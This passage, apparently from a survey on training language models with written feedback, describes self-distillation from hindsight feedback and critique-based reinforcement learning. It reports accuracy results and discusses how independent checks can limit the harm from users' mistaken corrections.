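$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

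where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 60% to 6%, its weight is −2.3, and if it raises an alternative from 10% to 70%, the alternative's weight is +1.9. In one of their examples, a model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback asks it to leave out $n$. The weights are close to zero except where the program sets the end of the range. The coaching in MIMESIS works in a similar way with notes from another language model.

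In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote programs for 131 contest problems. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests from running the programs, with none from people or another model. The comparison method, GRPO, scores several attempts at a problem and gives every token in an attempt the same weight, based on how far the attempt's score exceeds the group average. If all attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with self-distillation, which needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final result. The model seems to have practised on the same problems used to measure its accuracy, with half of the tests held back, so these figures may not carry over to new problems.

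Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the model saw in hindsight:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another of the model's attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

A correct solution serves as a demonstration, in this case one the model found itself. The table suggests that explaining a mistake and showing the right answer help in different ways. But on a problem the model has never solved, it has only the error messages. A system that meets an unfamiliar request is usually in the same position.

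The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback. It gave little advantage over GRPO with the smallest models in one family, and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another. It caused only mild forgetting. The average score on four tests unrelated to the training fell from 43.5 to 42.4, compared with 41.8 after GRPO.

### Learning to do without the critic

Usually no critic is present when a customer asks a question, so the model has to learn from criticism during training. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with criticism teaches the model to revise its answer after a critique, but improves its first answers hardly more than training on the reward alone.

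In their first method, the model answers, receives a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then makes the revised answer more likely as a first response, with a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight first attempts are right, but all eight are right after the critiques. The first attempts average 0.25, so each revision gets a weight of 0.75. If the revisions' own average of 1 were subtracted instead, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing. In the second method, the model learns to predict the critique alongside its ordinary training.

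The table shows the accuracy of first answers, without any critique in the test, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| Reward only | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| Reward, with critiques in the conversation | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Learning from revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% |

The model was trained and tested on the same kind of puzzle, Knights and Knaves, in which some speakers always lie. In mathematics, where the training problems came from a different collection than the test problems, the gain over reward alone was only 2 to 4 points. Critiques may therefore help most with the kind of request they concern.

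When Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a single sentence on whether the model's answer was right, learning from revised answers worked less well on both kinds of problem, so the explanation mattered too. Part of its value may have come from the critic, a language model with 235 billion parameters. A critic that can solve the puzzle may give away much of the solution, which an ordinary user with a complaint could not do. *MulFeRL* (2026), a related method, takes its written feedback from GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how well human criticism would work either.

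### When the correction is wrong

People's corrections will sometimes be mistaken, and a model that responds readily to criticism will respond to wrong criticism too. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with the critique kept in their prompt may learn to follow any critique, whether or not it is correct.

A wrong correction does less harm if something else checks the result. Suppose a user insists that Sakoon doesn't serve lunch, although the database shows that it does. In Hübotter and colleagues' basic method, the feedback alone determines the weights, so training would push the model towards the false answer. In Song and colleagues' first method, the revised answer also needs a high reward. If a program checks answers against the database, the false revision gets no reward and its weight is zero or negative.

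This protection requires an independent check. In a restaurant search, a database can check facts, but not everything a user might object to, such as whether the system should have asked about the area first. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues showed that human trainers can teach a dialogue system such choices directly. For language-model agents, the closest test with real users' criticism is Liu, Zhang and Choi's training on rewritten replies, which had mixed results.
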